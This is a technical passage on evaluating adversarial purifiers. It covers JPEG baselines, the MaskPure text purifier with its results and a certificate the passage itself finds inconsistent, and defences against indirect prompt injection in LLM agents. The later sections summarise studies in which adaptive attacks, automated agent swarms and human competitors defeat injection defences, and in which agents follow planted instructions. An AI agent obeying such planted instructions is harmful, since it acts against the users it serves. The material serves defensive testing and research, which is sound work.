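At quality 20, almost ten points of JPEG's apparent robustness came from the attacker having prepared for the wrong range of quality settings. At quality 50, which is close to the original range, the wider attack made hardly any difference. Rounding explains only part of JPEG's effect, since the share of changes it was predicted to erase had a correlation of only 0.19 with accuracy on these images.

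A tester who compares a purifier with JPEG should therefore design the attack for the JPEG quality setting that the defence uses. Otherwise, heavy compression will seem more robust than it is because the attack wasn't designed for it.

### Purifiers for text

Text has no pixel values to shift, so "a small change" needs another definition. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) counts the positions at which two texts have different words. This is easy to measure but doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes one word and also the correct label.

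Attacks on text classifiers limit which words they may substitute. TextFooler, for example, chooses substitutes from a list of synonyms. In tests by Gietz and Kalita, an undefended news classifier kept 29.5% accuracy under attack when the list had 12 synonyms per word and 16.5% when it had 50. An attack budget for text should state how many words may change and what may replace them, and readers should check that the altered texts still fit their original labels. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* notes that researchers have not agreed on an automatic measure of how natural a text is.

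MaskPure imitates diffusion purification with words:

1. Make 11 copies of the text and hide a random 30% of the words in each.

2. Fill the gaps with a language model that predicts missing words from their context.

3. Classify every copy and combine the 11 results.

The comparison with diffusion is limited because a diffusion purifier adds noise to every pixel, whereas MaskPure leaves any given word visible in 70% of copies on average. If the attacker changes one word, most of the 11 copies will hide it only about 8% of the time. Much of any protection must therefore come from changes to the surrounding words, which can disturb the attack even when the altered word is still visible.

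Gietz and Kalita tried three ways of combining the results on 1,000 news texts. Clean accuracy was about 96% with all three. DeepWordBug is an attack that misspells words.

| Output of the defended system | Accuracy under TextFooler, 50 synonyms | Accuracy under DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 16.5 | 37.1 |
| Average class scores | 53.5 | 68.9 |
| Share of votes for each class | 69.3 | 79.2 |
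| Winning class only | 84.0 | 87.8 |

The systems in the last two rows make the same decisions, because both choose the class with the most votes, and differ only in what the attacker sees. TextFooler tries replacements and keeps those that lower the score of the correct class. If the system reveals only the winning class, the attacker gets no sign of progress until the label changes. The 15-point difference between 69.3% and 84.0% therefore comes from a weakness of the attack. A tester could confirm this by running the texts that defeat the version with vote shares through the version that reveals only the winner.

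Gietz and Kalita also derive a certificate. Let p be the probability that a masked and refilled copy gets the right label. If the attacker changes d of j words and each copy keeps k words visible, p falls by at most

β · (1 − C(j − d, k) / C(j, k))

The bracketed term is the probability that at least one of the changed positions stays visible, and β is the probability that such a copy of the original text gets the right label. A guarantee requires p to stay above one half.

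With 30% masking and one changed word, subtracting this expression from p leaves the probability that a copy both hides the changed position and gets the right label. This probability can't exceed 30%, so the formula can't certify even one changed word. But Gietz and Kalita report a median certified robustness of one word at this setting, which is hard to reconcile with their inequality.

They acknowledge that better attacks on majority voting are needed. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, which covers work up to May 2026, found no published adaptive attack on MaskPure, on two related text purifiers or on CoDefend, a purifier for models that read both images and text. TextFooler and DeepWordBug queried the complete MaskPure system, but neither was designed to defeat its masking and voting. The survey proposes attacks that compute gradients through the purifier, as researchers already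 do for images.

### Injected instructions

Many attacks on language-model agents do not use small changes. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in a web page, email or other document, hoping the agent will follow it. A text purifier tries to remove such instructions before the agent reads them.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simple purifier: a language model that rewrites whatever the agent's tools return and removes anything that looks like an instruction from an attacker. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted instructions, attack success fell from 57.7% to 0%. The share of unattacked tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 83.0% to 74.1%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues sensibly concluded that the attacks in such benchmarks are too weak, and proposed a stronger sequence of attacks that ends with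 an adaptive one.

Crude filters can also damage useful content. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that imitate the characters separating one piece of data from the next. Removing all such characters makes the attacks succeed less often but corrupts web addresses and file paths that the agent needs.

Adaptive attacks have been as effective against defences for language-model agents as they were against image purifiers. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) broke all eight defences they tested, including a purifier that paraphrases untrusted text, with success rates above 50%. They used 100 cases and two small models, and did not measure how much the defences impair normal use.

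*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against injected instructions or against users who try to obtain forbidden answers. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Gradient attacks were less dependable than on images, because text can only be changed in whole words and small changes in wording can have unpredictable effects. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 human participants in a competition together found a successful attack for every case.

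The largest recent test shows how much the result depends on the attacker's ability. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used groups of AI agents to search, in 100 scenarios, for injections that would make the target model take a harmless but unrelated action. The most robust target, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in every scenario when weaker Gemini models ran the attack with up to 150 tries. When Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, it resisted in 87% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 66% within 320. Three open-weight models resisted in only 1%.

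Kurakin and colleagues switched off all defences outside the Gemini models, so their results provide no direct evidence about purifiers. The results do show that a robustness figure for a text defence needs to be reported with the name of the attacking model and the number of tries. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most published success rates for injections still come from fixed sets of attacks.

Purifiers also compete with defences that leave the input unchanged. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks designed to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits cases where the developer can specify exactly what must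 not be revealed. It belongs in the comparison for the same reason that JPEG compression belongs in image tests.

### Which rules need new definitions

Several rules apply to agents and text without change. The tester should attack the complete system, fix the readout in advance, compare defences at similar clean cost and confirm the result on fresh inputs. Accuracy under attack also remains an upper bound. Other parts of the image protocol need a replacement:

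| In image tests | For word changes | For injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A norm and a budget ε | Number of changed words, permitted replacements and a check on meaning | Which content the attacker can write, and how much of it |
| Correct label | Correct label | User's task completed, and attacker's task not carried out |
| PGD with EOT | Search against the purifier and its voting rule | Several automated searches and human attackers |
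| Attack steps and random draws | Number of queries and the scores revealed | Number of tries and the attacking model |

An agent given injected instructions can complete the user's task and also follow the attacker, so the tester has to report how often it does each. In the AgentDojo test, an agent without a defence completed the user's task in 50.0% of attacked cases and followed the attacker in 57.7%. These add up to 107.7%, so it must have done both in at least 7.7% of cases. A tester who measured only task completion would count such cases as successes for the defence.

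*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a harder case, where the attacker wants the same kind of output as the user. If the user asks a question about a document, the attacker can plant a false answer in the document instead of an instruction. The false answer looks like any other statement there, so a purifier that searches for instructions has nothing to remove.
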